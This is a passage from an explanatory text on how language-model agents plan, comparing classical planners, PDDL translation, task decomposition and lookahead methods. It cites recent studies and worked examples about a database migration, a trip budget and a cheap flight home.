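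Gemini's results also varied widely by domain, which its total doesn't show. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where the agent collects tools to tighten nuts, and 44 in Childsnack, where it serves sandwiches to children with allergies. The best classical planner solved 38 and 31, respectively. But Gemini solved only 16 tasks in Rovers, where planetary rovers have to coordinate their sampling and photography, while LAMA solved 34. In Sokoban, where the agent can push boxes but not pull them, Gemini solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini also failed 9 of the 45 tasks in Miconic, an elevator problem that all three classical planners solved completely.

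Length may be part of the difficulty, since the longest plans that LAMA found in these three domains have between 860 and 1,438 steps. Blocksworld plans can be just as long, but Gemini often used the simple strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. Someone who knew in advance whether Gemini or Scorpion Maidu was better in each domain could have used the better one each time and solved 279 tasks, 34 more than Gemini solved alone.

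The classical planners need far less computing power than the language models. They run on one processor core and usually finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single task.

All 360 tasks asked for any valid plan. Optimal planning asks for the shortest plan or, if actions are weighted, the one with the lowest total weight. A validator can confirm that a plan works by going through it once, but confirming that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter sequence. Some classical planners can guarantee an optimal plan, but Corrêa and colleagues know of no method that does so when a language model writes the plan. Gemini's Blocksworld strategy illustrates the difference between valid and optimal plans. Moving the top block of a ten-block tower to the table takes one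 move. A planner that always dismantled the tower and rebuilt the rest would take 17, and a validator would accept both plans.

Direct generation alone does not guarantee a valid plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and an agent without a validator could have started carrying out an invalid one. The model's failure to find a plan also does not show that none exists.

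The study also gave every model the complete rules, but an agent planning the weekend in Nanjing has to find out for itself that a museum is closed or a train is full. *DeepPlanning* tests this, and most of GPT-5.2's itineraries there contained at least one mistake. Language models can now plan, but they match classical planners only on tasks where somebody has already written down what every action requires and does.

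### The model translates and a planner solves

A classical planner needs a domain file, which defines the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In LLM+P, a 2023 system, the domain file is fixed. For each request, the language model writes only the problem file, and a classical planner finds the plan. Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff point out in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) that this suits a setting where the available actions stay the same, but not one where they keep changing.

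Any plan the planner returns is valid for the problem it received. If the planner examines every reachable state without finding the goal, no plan exists for that problem. Neither guarantee covers the translation of the original task into that problem.

Suppose a model translates the whole table for the database move but leaves out one precondition, that the agent must verify the copy before switching. Switching now has no preconditions. The goal is that users work on the new server and the old data is gone, so a planner looking for the shortest plan returns just two actions, switching the users to the new server and then deleting the old data. It leaves out the backup and the copy because nothing in the file requires them. A validator would approve the plan because it checks against the same faulty file. The data would survive only because deletion still requires the client's confirmation,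 and the client would notice that the new server is empty.

Models often leave out preconditions when they write planning actions. For *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 new planning domains by hand and asked nine models, the newest being GPT-5 mini, to write the actions from descriptions. In the easy and medium domains, the better models nearly always wrote PDDL that a parser accepted. The researchers then generated plans from the model's version and the true version, and checked whether each plan also worked under the other's rules. GPT-5 mini did best, but its version matched the true one in only 5 of 16 domains. In the eight hard domains, the most common mismatch was a model's version that accepted the correct plan but also produced plans that the true rules forbid.

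*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* suggests that people usually state what an action does but leave its conditions implicit. For example, "switch users to the new server" states an effect but leaves the reader to infer that the copy must be checked first. In the paper's experiments, models also corrected their PDDL in response to error messages. When a model wrote one action at a time, up to three rounds of correction raised the average share of files that the parser accepted from 65% to 93%. The corrections worked well for syntax and undeclared terms, but errors of meaning, such as an object of the wrong type, often remained. A parser also cannot detect a condition that the model never wrote down.

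### Compiling the rules from a tool catalogue

In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) take the rules from an agent's existing tool catalogue instead of asking a model for them. The catalogue lists each tool's inputs and often its outputs. An ordinary program converts it into PDDL, where a tool's required inputs become its preconditions and its outputs become its effects. If a forecast tool needs coordinates and a city lookup returns them, the planner can work out that the lookup comes first.

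The planner can't know the values in advance, so it tracks only whether some value is available. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The request takes these steps:

1. A language model lists the results that the user wants, here three forecasts. Each becomes a separate goal.
2. The search program finds the shortest plan, which has one city lookup, one date conversion and three forecasts.
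3. Before each call, a language model points to the source of every input, such as the user's message or an earlier result. A program copies or converts the value, so the model cannot invent one.
4. After the Paris forecast, no source contains the coordinates of Nice. The model proposes a second lookup, and the program accepts it only if the rest of the plan remains valid. A second date conversion enters the plan in the same way, so five planned actions become seven calls.
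5. After each forecast, a language model checks that the city and day are right, and only then does the program mark that goal as complete.

The program guarantees that the preconditions of every call hold when the agent makes it. If the search examines all reachable states and finds no plan, no sequence of calls that passes the program's checks can fulfil the request. Both statements apply only to the rules in the compiled catalogue. The search stops after 2,048 states, and if it reaches that limit without finding a plan, one may still exist.

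The model may still cite the coordinates of Nice for the Paris forecast, and the check comes only after the call. A late check is harmless for a forecast but not for a payment. Catalogues also leave out many conditions, such as the need for cellular service to send a message from a phone. Shrestha and colleagues wrote these conditions by hand for one benchmark.

They tested the method on four benchmarks. ToolSandbox has conversations in which some tools work only with certain device settings, and ComplexFuncBench has travel requests. BFCL multi-turn checks the state the agent leaves after a conversation, and τ²-bench retail has customers who want to change or return orders. To isolate the value of search, they also ran a version in which a language model ordered the calls instead and everything else stayed the same. The first three columns of figures below are scores in percent for gpt-oss-20b,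 a small open model from OpenAI. The last column is search's lead over model ordering, in percentage points, when GPT-5 mini ran the agent.

| Benchmark | Ordinary agent | Model orders the calls | Search orders the calls | Lead of search with GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 52.3 | 64.4 | 81.2 | 4.8 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 47.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 3.2 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 34.0 | 42.0 | 52.0 | 2.0 |
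| τ²-bench retail | 47.4 | 53.5 | 61.4 | 3.5 |

Search raised gpt-oss-20b's scores by 4 to 17 points and GPT-5 mini's by 2 to 5, though only GPT-5 mini's gain on ToolSandbox was clearly larger than chance would explain. GPT-5 mini, the stronger model, gained less partly because it makes fewer planning errors. When the models ordered the calls themselves, 23% of gpt-oss-20b's turns ended because it could not write a valid plan even after one repair, compared with 4% of GPT-5 mini's.

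The full method still beat an ordinary GPT-5 mini agent by 5 to 14 points on these benchmarks. On three of the four, more than half of that gain remained when the model ordered the calls, so most of it came from other parts of the method, such as the separate goals and the checks on inputs and results.

The researchers also tried a simpler planner that works backwards from each goal to the tools it needs and doesn't account for one action undoing another. It did about as well as search overall, but on the ToolSandbox tasks that depend on device settings, search scored 98.4, about 9 points more than the simpler planner. This fits Bylander's result that planning is hardest when actions can undo what others rely on. An ordinary agent scored 62.8 on those tasks, and 79.6 when it received the same rules as written notes, so knowing the rules accounts for only part of the gap between the ordinary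 agent and search.

With gpt-oss-20b, the method used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. The extra computation does not explain the gains, because the ordinary agent improved by only 3 to 6 points when it was allowed to use a similar number of tokens to check its own work.

A formal solver can also help when a request is impossible. Vieira da Silva and colleagues built an assistant that uses a solver to find plans for a modular factory. If no plan exists, the solver returns a set of conflicting constraints, and a language model explains the conflict and proposes a change to the factory's description. In a very small test, the assistant produced a concrete proposal for three of four impossible requests. A person has to approve every change, which is sensible because deleting a true constraint is often the easiest way to make a plan appear possible.

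### Breaking the goal into subgoals

An agent can also split the goal into a list of subgoals and find the actions for each one separately. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), for example, the high-level plan is a list of steps, and the agent turns each step into clicks and searches. Often one model writes the subgoals and other models carry them out.

Splitting a plan at an intermediate state helps because short plans are much easier to find than long ones. With 20 possible actions at each of 10 steps, there are about ten trillion possible sequences. Fixing the state that the plan should reach halfway reduces these to two sets of 20⁵, or 6.4 million in total. But the agent has to choose that state well, and the second half must not undo what the first half achieved.

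The Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three blocks, shows how planning for subgoals one at a time can fail. Each subgoal has a valid plan, but the agent has to undo the first subgoal to achieve the second, in either order. Starting with "B on C" buries A under the other two blocks. Starting with "A on B" means the agent has to take A off again to get B onto C.

*Inspire or Predict?* (2025) describes an algorithm that looks for such conflicts by combining graphs of the present state and the goal and checking for cycles. Here the goal puts A on B and B on C, while the present state has C on A, which forms a cycle. The algorithm first plans how to reach an intermediate state without the conflict, such as one with C on the table. It then orders the subgoals so that later actions do not undo earlier ones.

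Subgoals can also conflict over a shared resource, such as a budget. Suppose an agent divides the 3,000 yuan for the Nanjing trip equally among a transport planner, a hotel planner and a planner for meals and tickets, so each gets 1,000 yuan. Meals and tickets cost 1,428 yuan in the sample itinerary, so their planner would have to reject its part even though the whole trip fits the budget.

Some systems specify what each part of a plan requires and guarantees. *Soteria* (2026) turns every standard procedure into a sub-plan with a contract that states its inputs and guarantees that it will either complete the request or safely deny it. If a customer wants to cancel a reservation and get a refund, the planner only has to combine the cancellation and refund sub-plans, without considering their internal steps. This helps only if the contracts include every effect that matters. For example, if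 cancelling erased the payment record needed for the refund, the cancellation contract would have to include that effect.

Programming agents often put the plan in a file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a separate planning agent that writes a file covering the goal, context, files to modify, new files, implementation steps, verification criteria and risks. The user approves the plan or asks for changes before the main agent starts. An earlier design switched the main agent into a read-only planning mode, but the agent sometimes failed to switch back and a person had to intervene. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which examined plan files in open-source projects, lists as an open question whether such files improve the resulting work.

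### Does decomposition help?

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, which tests three open models on four benchmarks. The agent acted step by step without a plan in one condition, and in another it wrote a plan and kept it in view while acting. The researchers also built programs that each enforce one kind of plan. One makes the agent follow a complete plan without changes, and another has a coordinating model split the task into subgoals and hand them to workers.

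DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the following success rates, in percent, on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs:

| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44 | 38 |
| Written plan kept in view | 48 | 36 |
| Complete plan, enforced | 56 | 37 |
| Subgoals handed to workers | 84 | 44 |

Splitting the task worked better than acting without a plan for all three models on three of the four benchmarks. On Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it lowered success for two of the models. Merely writing a plan down had little effect, partly because the agents often departed from it.

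That seems to conflict with *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent. The standard plan in that study is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix the bug and check the fix. All four models fixed fewer bugs when this plan was removed from their instructions. But people wrote this plan based on long experience with repairing software. The models in Oota and colleagues' study wrote their own plans, which may have included little that the models would not have done anyway.

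Even a good general plan can make a model fail at particular tasks. Each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without a plan that it failed to fix with one. Chance explains many of these, but in others Liu and colleagues found that the model had followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test, and then kept changing its fix to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. An incomplete plan was often worse than none. GPT-5 mini performed much worse when the researchers removed only the checking step from the instructions.

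The benefit also depends on the model. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, switched a planning tool on and off for four open models. The tool helped the weaker models keep working long enough to attempt a fix, which raised their success and their costs. For the stronger models, it mainly saved money by cutting repeated checks, and their success barely changed. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports something similar for robots controlled by recent frontier models. An extra call that divided the task into subtasks slowed the work without improving performance.

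Requiring a model to write its plan in a set format can reduce accuracy. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, compared ten models with and without a planning step. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 15.7 percentage points to a loss of 32.3, and the slowest case took 31 times as long as working without a plan. They attribute the losses to models failing to produce the required format, not to worse reasoning.

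If one model plans and another executes, the planner should usually be the stronger model. In *PEAR* (2025), most pairs of models scored around 65% or higher, but pairs with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner reached only about 30%. Replacing the executor with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not help. A planner that runs only once also has to plan without seeing the results of its steps. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), the planner sees the goal and a screenshot of the first web page, so it has to write steps for pages it has never seen.

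### Choosing a method

Translation is worth the effort when the same actions serve many requests and someone can write down their rules once, as with refunds and database moves. It is more worthwhile if actions can undo one another, if mistakes are permanent, or if the principal needs an optimal plan or proof that no plan exists. It is also more worthwhile if the agent runs on a small, cheap model, because search helped gpt-oss-20b much more than GPT-5 mini. The rules should come from a tool catalogue or a person who knows the job, because the planner's guarantee is worth little if a model has to invent them for each request.

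Direct generation suits tasks whose conditions are impractical to formalise, such as planning a weekend that won't tire out someone's father. It is the natural starting point for a strong model and a task of moderate length, provided that something checks the plan or mistakes are easy to reverse. An agent that can run programs can also pass parts of a task that have strict rules and many possible orderings to a classical planner.

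Splitting the job makes sense when its parts are mostly independent, when a proven procedure exists for each part, or when the model loses track of the whole job. Before splitting, the agent should list what the parts share, such as a budget, a deadline or a server, and have one planner make all decisions about those things. In the Nanjing example, one planner would control the 3,000 yuan budget and ask the others for several options with prices, instead of giving each a fixed share.

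The methods also work well together. For the database, a language model can turn the client's message into a goal, and a planner can order the six actions under rules an engineer has approved. For the trip, a model can choose the sights and the pace while a program adds up the costs and compares the train times with the museum's opening hours.

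## Looking far enough ahead

An agent without a written plan chooses one action at a time, so the order of its actions depends on how it compares the options at each step. An agent that plans shallowly, or myopically, compares options by their immediate merit and gives little or no weight to what each one will require later.

### A cheap flight home

A traveller asks an agent to get her home as cheaply as possible. One flight costs 80 euros but lands after the last train, so she would also need a hotel and a morning train ticket, which together cost 150. Another flight costs 130 and lands in time for a train that costs 20. A greedy agent, which takes the best-looking option at each step, buys the 80-euro flight, and the journey costs 230 euros instead of 150. Each choice is easy to defend by itself, because the agent bought the cheaper flight and, after it landed, she had to stay in a hotel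 until the morning train.

Lookahead means working out what follows from an action before choosing it. With one step of lookahead, the agent adds the cost of the next decision to the price of each flight. The total is 80 + 150 = 230 with the cheaper ticket and 130 + 20 = 150 with the more expensive one, so the agent buys the more expensive ticket.

Looking one step ahead is enough here only because the extra cost comes right after the flight. Suppose the cheap flight lands at a different airport, where a free shuttle takes passengers to the railway station but arrives after the last train. The decision after the flight then costs nothing and the 150 comes one decision later, so looking one step ahead would miss it.

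| Option | Flight | Next leg | Leg after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight, original version | 80 | 150 | none | 230 |
| Cheap flight with shuttle | 80 | 0 | 150 | 230 |
| More expensive flight | 130 | 20 | none | 150 |

With one step of lookahead, the agent now compares 80 with 150 and buys the wrong ticket. It needs two steps. For any depth of lookahead, some itinerary has a problem that only appears one step later. Each extra step also multiplies the number of sequences to compare, so the computation grows quickly.

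### What the theory proves

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved general versions of these failures in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. In their setting, every action has one certain outcome and brings a reward, and the agent tries to maximize the total. A greedy agent has a score for each action in each state and takes the highest-scoring action. The theorems assume nothing about how well the score reflects later rewards.

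The first theorem is that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. For any two actions that the score ranks differently, we can construct a world in which the preferred action leads to nothing and the other leads to a reward of M one step later. The greedy agent gets 0 and the best possible agent gets M, which can be any number. For example, if an agent always buys the cheaper ticket, the later costs resulting from that choice could be 150 or 15,000.

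A natural remedy is beam search, which keeps the few partial plans with the best total scores so far and drops the rest. A beam of two would solve the original flight problem by keeping both flights, adding the next cost to each and choosing the total of 150 over 230. But Wang and colleagues prove that every fixed width fails on some problem. For a beam of width B, they construct a world with B + 1 decoys that score 1 and one good action that scores 0. The decoys fill the beam, so the search drops the good action before its reward appears. A beam of eight fails in the same way if there are nine cheap flights that all land too late.

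One step of lookahead is enough in the world from the first proof, because the agent adds the next reward to the present one and so takes M into account. The agent in this proof knows exactly what each action will do. A real agent may predict the next state wrongly, and the theorem does not cover that case.

The last result concerns lookahead that stops too soon. The agent adds up the first k rewards, starting with the action's own, and counts everything later as zero. Wang and colleagues show that in some worlds it falls short of the best possible total by at least

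R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where H is the horizon, R is the largest reward a single action can bring, and the brackets mean rounding down. To prove it, they join together stretches of k + 1 steps. Each stretch starts with a choice between a good and a bad branch. Neither branch pays anything for k steps, and then the good one pays R. Both branches look worthless to the agent, and the tie-breaking score favours the bad one. With 31 steps and k = 2, the agent misses ten rewards. With k = 5 it misses five.

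The two proofs count depth differently. In this formula, k = 1 covers only the action's own reward, so the agent has no lookahead. One step of lookahead in the flight example corresponds to k = 2.

The worst-case loss can be greater than the minimum given by the formula. In these worlds, an agent that chooses wrongly loses one reward and then gets another chance. If the first choice is final and the good branch gives a reward of R at every step after the k-th, an agent that chooses wrongly loses H − k rewards. With H = 31 and k = 2, it loses 29 rewards instead of ten.

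### When greedy choice is sound

All these proofs fix the score first and then put the reward where the score does not lead the agent. That is a fair way to establish a worst case, but a real agent may learn its scores from experience in the world it acts in.

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q acts optimally. In the flight example, this agent scores the two tickets by their full costs, 230 and 150, and buys the right one without looking ahead. Its choice would stay the same even if each estimate were wrong by almost 40 euros. In general, if every estimate is within ε of Q, one choice loses at most 2ε, so a task of H steps loses at most 2εH.

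The theorems therefore apply to agents whose scores reflect only the present step. Wang and colleagues assume that step-by-step reasoning by language models is this kind of greedy choice. But a model can write about the last train before it names a flight, and training can teach it to score late landings lower even if it writes no reasoning first.

Experiments with image models show that a single choice can reflect consequences several steps away. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained image and video generators on up to three million chess puzzles. The image model takes a picture of the board as input and marks one move, without searching alternatives. On 10,000 new puzzles, it marked the right move 56.0% of the time. Sacrifices are the hardest test because the player gives up a piece now for a later gain. On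 1,001 puzzles with sacrifices, the video model found the right move 47.9% of the time, compared with 16.4% for copying the move from the most similar training position. In one puzzle, the image model passed up an undefended rook, offered its queen twice and then gave checkmate.

The same method worked on maps where crossing different kinds of terrain carries different penalties. The researchers never showed the model these penalties. It found the route with the lowest total penalty on 87.5% of test maps. The route with the fewest steps had the lowest total penalty on only 59.2%.

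These models still depended on looking ahead, but it was done before training. They learned to reproduce moves taken from puzzle solutions and exact route-finding programs. This took a great many examples of one narrow kind of problem, and an agent that books travel rarely has three million solved itineraries to learn from. Even with that training, the chess models missed more than four puzzles in ten when they made a single attempt.

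### FLARE: simulate, pass back, take one step

Wang and colleagues also built a method, FLARE, that makes an agent look ahead before each action. It is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs, and works as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions worth considering.
2. The agent simulates 16 possible futures, each up to three steps long.
3. A language model compares the simulated futures and scores each one as a whole.
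4. The program passes each score back to every action on that path. An action's value is the average score of the futures that include it.
5. The agent takes the first action with the highest value, observes the new state and starts again. A later section covers how much of a plan to commit to.

Eight options at each of three steps make 512 possible futures, so 16 simulations cover only about 3% of them. To decide where to look next, the program picks the action with the highest

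value so far + 1.4 × √( ln N / (n + 1) )

where N is the number of simulations from this state and n is the number that tried this action. Suppose that after ten simulations, the cheap flight has an average score of 0.6 from nine tries and the expensive one has 0.3 from a single try. The formula gives 1.27 for the cheap flight and 1.80 for the expensive one, so the next simulation explores the expensive flight. One unlucky simulation does not rule it out.

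The main experiments used questions whose answers lie several links away in a large graph of facts. The agent starts at one entity, such as a person or place, and chooses which link to follow. The researchers made sure that every question had a path to its answer. They used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which all date from 2024 and were not trained to reason at length before answering.

The first column of figures in this table gives the average percentage of correct answers on ComplexWebQuestions, the dataset with the lowest scores, across four models in two agent frameworks. The other two columns combine three datasets.

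| Method | Correct answers | Takes a trap first | Recovers after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search (width 8) | 63.3 | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Simple lookahead (depth 2) | 66.5 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 17.8 | 29.7 |

A trap is a first link that scores well immediately but cuts off the answer or makes the path to it much longer. The researchers deliberately looked for traps, so 55.6% is not an estimate of how often greedy agents go wrong on ordinary questions. The recovery rates are more informative. A greedy agent made its first error after 1.6 steps on average and then reached the answer in only about one in 19 cases. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct link, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap.

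FLARE also helped small models compete with larger ones. In one framework, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE answered 73.9% of ComplexWebQuestions questions correctly, against 68.6% for a greedy GPT-4o. In the other framework, both scored about 58%.

These results do not show which part of FLARE matters most. The simple lookahead adds up scores for single steps, while FLARE uses a language model to compare whole futures and looks one step further. Some of its lead may come from better evaluation rather than from passing values back. Most of its remaining failures were of another kind, such as going in loops or stopping before it reached the answer.

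The researchers then tried FLARE on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, where some plausible actions lead to dead ends. With GPT-4o mini, an ordinary agent completed 61.3% of tasks and one with FLARE completed 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without a search program. That 0.4-point gap is less than one task in 200. The comparison is loose, since training produces a different model, but it supports the point about good scores. Training can give an agent roughly as much foresight as search does.

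FLARE also requires the agent to simulate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, a study from early 2026, tested agents that could choose whether to use a simulator. GPT and Qwen models often did not use it. Agents that did sometimes looked at only one possible future, or trusted their own confident reasoning over the simulation's prediction. Before an expensive or permanent action, it is safer for the harness, the software that runs the agent, to start the simulation automatically.

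### The four-in-a-row study

Newer models write long reasoning before they act, often with sentences such as "if I play here, they must block there." *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these imagined future moves affect the decision.

They used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a row wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. Strategies for this game are less common online than chess strategies, so a model is less likely to play from memory. The researchers had 27 models, mostly from 2025, play 1,404 games against each other. Only 14 made their full reasoning available, which left 9,696 reasoning traces to analyse. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves and replies the playing model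 had considered. A person also converted 140 of the traces by hand. The two trees were identical in 75% of cases, and most of the others differed by only one move.

The deepest line in a trace was 1.78 moves long on average, counting each player's move separately. The averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. An earlier study of people playing the same game inferred from their choice of moves that they looked four to six moves ahead. The methods differ, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

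Models that considered more moves won more often. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves a model considered, its search depth no longer helped predict its win rate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning widened the search of two very small models, with 20 and 50 million parameters, while the maximum depth stayed about the same.

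The researchers then tested which rule best predicts the move a model finally plays. Each rule starts from a formula that rates a board by the patterns on it, such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square open. A full-tree rule rates the boards at the ends of the imagined lines and works backwards, assuming that each player chooses what is best for them. A myopic rule rates only the board straight after each candidate move. A third rule mixes the two:

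value = (1 − γ) × rating of this board + γ × value after the best next move

"Best" means best for whoever moves next. Suppose move A leads to a board rated 5, but the opponent's reply lowers the rating to −3, while move B leads to a board rated 2 that falls only to 1. The rule is myopic at γ = 0 and picks A, but at γ = 1 it uses the full tree and picks B. The choice switches at γ = 3/7, or about 0.43.

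The myopic rule predicted the moves of all 13 models with enough data better than the full-tree rule. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general way of rating boards, γ was still zero for ten of the 13, but it reached 0.44 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. A few models may therefore give deeper moves some weight.

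A second experiment changed the reasoning. For three models, the researchers deleted parts of a trace, gave the rest back to the model and had it choose again. Deleting only the paragraphs that announce the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. When they also deleted everything about the chosen move, the three models switched in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns, so the reasoning does affect the choice. But restoring only the paragraphs that discuss the chosen move, without the opponent's replies, lowered the rates to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the replies as well lowered them by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

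This is good evidence that the text about later moves mattered little, but it does not completely rule out an influence. A restored paragraph might contain a verdict, such as "this move looks strong", that the model had reached by thinking about replies.

A "myopic" model can still take the opponent's next move into account without simulating it, by giving a low score to any board on which the opponent has three in a row and an open fourth square. The models that gave the most weight to the opponent's threats won most often, which may have been due to better scoring rather than deeper search.

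Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant moves may be sensible. If a model predicts each board correctly only 80% of the time, it gets a line of six moves right about 26% of the time, so acting on the last board would often do harm. Other explanations are that the models cannot reliably pass values back through a long text, or that they have learned to respond to obvious threats instead.

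The study covers one game. Of the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, none came from Anthropic, Google or xAI, and only GPT-OSS-120B came from OpenAI. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in the tournament, but their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

Even a full trace can be misleading about how a model chose its move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from noughts and crosses, in which a model chose the best move even though it described the board as having two Os and one empty square when it had one O and six empty squares.

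### Long plans that need little comparison

A long plan does not always need much lookahead. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, language models wrote some valid plans of more than 1,000 steps. Even a planner that looks fewer than two moves ahead could write a plan that long if a repeatable procedure gave it the right next step every time. Other problems require the agent to compare futures that look equally good at first.

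Blocksworld, the puzzle of rearranging towers of blocks, is often of the first kind. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on it in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). In their simplest large example, the goal is to put block b3 on block b16. Seven blocks lie on top of b3 and three on top of b16. The agent has to move all ten, and each takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. Moving b3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 steps. The agent needs to keep track of which block is on top, but it never has to choose between two promising courses of action.

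Gemini's reasoning fits such a procedure. In its summaries, it lists the blocks above each target and then clears them one by one. Its reasoning also grew steadily with the length of the plan, by about 47 tokens per step. A search through alternatives would usually grow much faster.

The researchers then made the procedure less useful by giving each tower two of the blocks needed for the goal. Clearing one target could now disturb another, so the order mattered more. Gemini still found a valid plan for about 58% of the problems, the same as before, but the share it solved with the shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. Bohnet and colleagues also write that Gemini's successful plans in the original version were exactly the optimal length, which is hard to reconcile with the 21% figure, so the fall between the two versions is better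 evidence than either figure alone.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found a similar division. Models did well on Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle with a simple known procedure, but failed on constraint satisfaction problems, where many choices have to fit together at once.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same division in the abilities of small open models. They tested models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems, such as which actions are possible now and which facts can never become true. The pattern of right and wrong answers suggested two separate abilities. The first is tracking what each action needs and changes. The second is recognizing which states are reachable and what every valid plan must pass through. In the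 flight example, the agent would use the first ability to work out that buying a ticket uses up 80 euros, and the second to see that no train home is reachable after a late landing.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. In the best-fitting statistical model, the chances of success multiply, so an AI model with a 90% chance on the first part of a question and a 20% chance on the second answers correctly 18% of the time. This could explain why a model that reliably carries out a 100-step procedure can still buy the wrong ticket. However, Huang and colleagues did not test any of the large models that write the longest plans.

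The strongest models of late 2026 do well even when later events determine the best choice. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches of 50 newly generated card games, which no model could have memorised. For each game, the researchers measured how much the ranking of the available actions depends on what happens later in the deal. The top models' lead over the weakest was 1.89 chips per game larger in the third of games with the strongest dependence than in the third with the weakest. In the 27 games for which the researchers could calculate perfect play, 99.1% of the decisions made by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were optimal.

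The hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how close to perfect the models' play is in them. The results also don't show how the models choose their moves. In games that depend heavily on later play, models won more chips when their written reasoning planned further ahead, but this is a correlation. A model that had learned to rate positions very well, without simulating later moves, could win just as often. For someone who relies on an agent, the difference matters mainly when the task is unlike anything in the model's training, because a learned rating may then be wrong while a correct simulation still works.

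### Choosing how deep to look

An agent should look ahead at least until the remaining costs no longer depend on its choice. For the traveller, that is when she gets home. If this is too far, the agent can stop earlier and add an estimate of the remaining cost instead of counting it as zero. In the shuttle version, one step of lookahead gives 80 + 0 for the cheap flight. If the agent knows that missing the last train usually costs about 150, it adds that and gets 230, which is enough for it to choose the right ticket.

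Looking further ahead takes more computation and makes prediction errors more likely. If an agent predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, it gets three steps entirely right in 73% of cases and ten steps in 35%. It therefore makes sense to save deep lookahead for choices that are expensive or hard to undo, such as a non-refundable flight, and to check the facts that those choices depend on. The agent can choose greedily when little is at stake, such as when picking a café at the station.

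A single successful booking does not show that an agent looks ahead. If the last train left an hour later, the cheap flight would connect with it, the journey would cost 80 + 20 = 100, and a greedy agent would be right. A better test gives the agent both versions and checks whether it changes flights. An agent that buys the same ticket in both is not taking the train into account, however sensible its explanation sounds. Razlighi and colleagues ran an equivalent test in chess by changing one piece so that a different move became best. Their image model found the new best move 39.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for copying from similar positions.

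## Checking the plan before acting

A mistake in a plan does the least harm if someone finds it before the agent takes the first action. Checking a plan is also much easier than producing one, because the checker only has to follow one sequence of actions.

### Stepping through a plan

The checker starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order. For each action, it tests whether the preconditions hold, updates the state, and tests whether the plan is still within any overall limits, such as a budget. After the last action, it tests whether the final state meets the goal.

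Suppose an agent proposes to move the client's database in this order: back up, prepare the server, copy, switch, verify, and delete the old data. Users return to work before the verification, so the downtime falls from 25 minutes to 17.

| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? | What changes | Downtime so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | The old server holds the data | Yes | A backup exists | 0 min |
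| 2. Prepare server | None | Yes | The new server is ready | 0 min |
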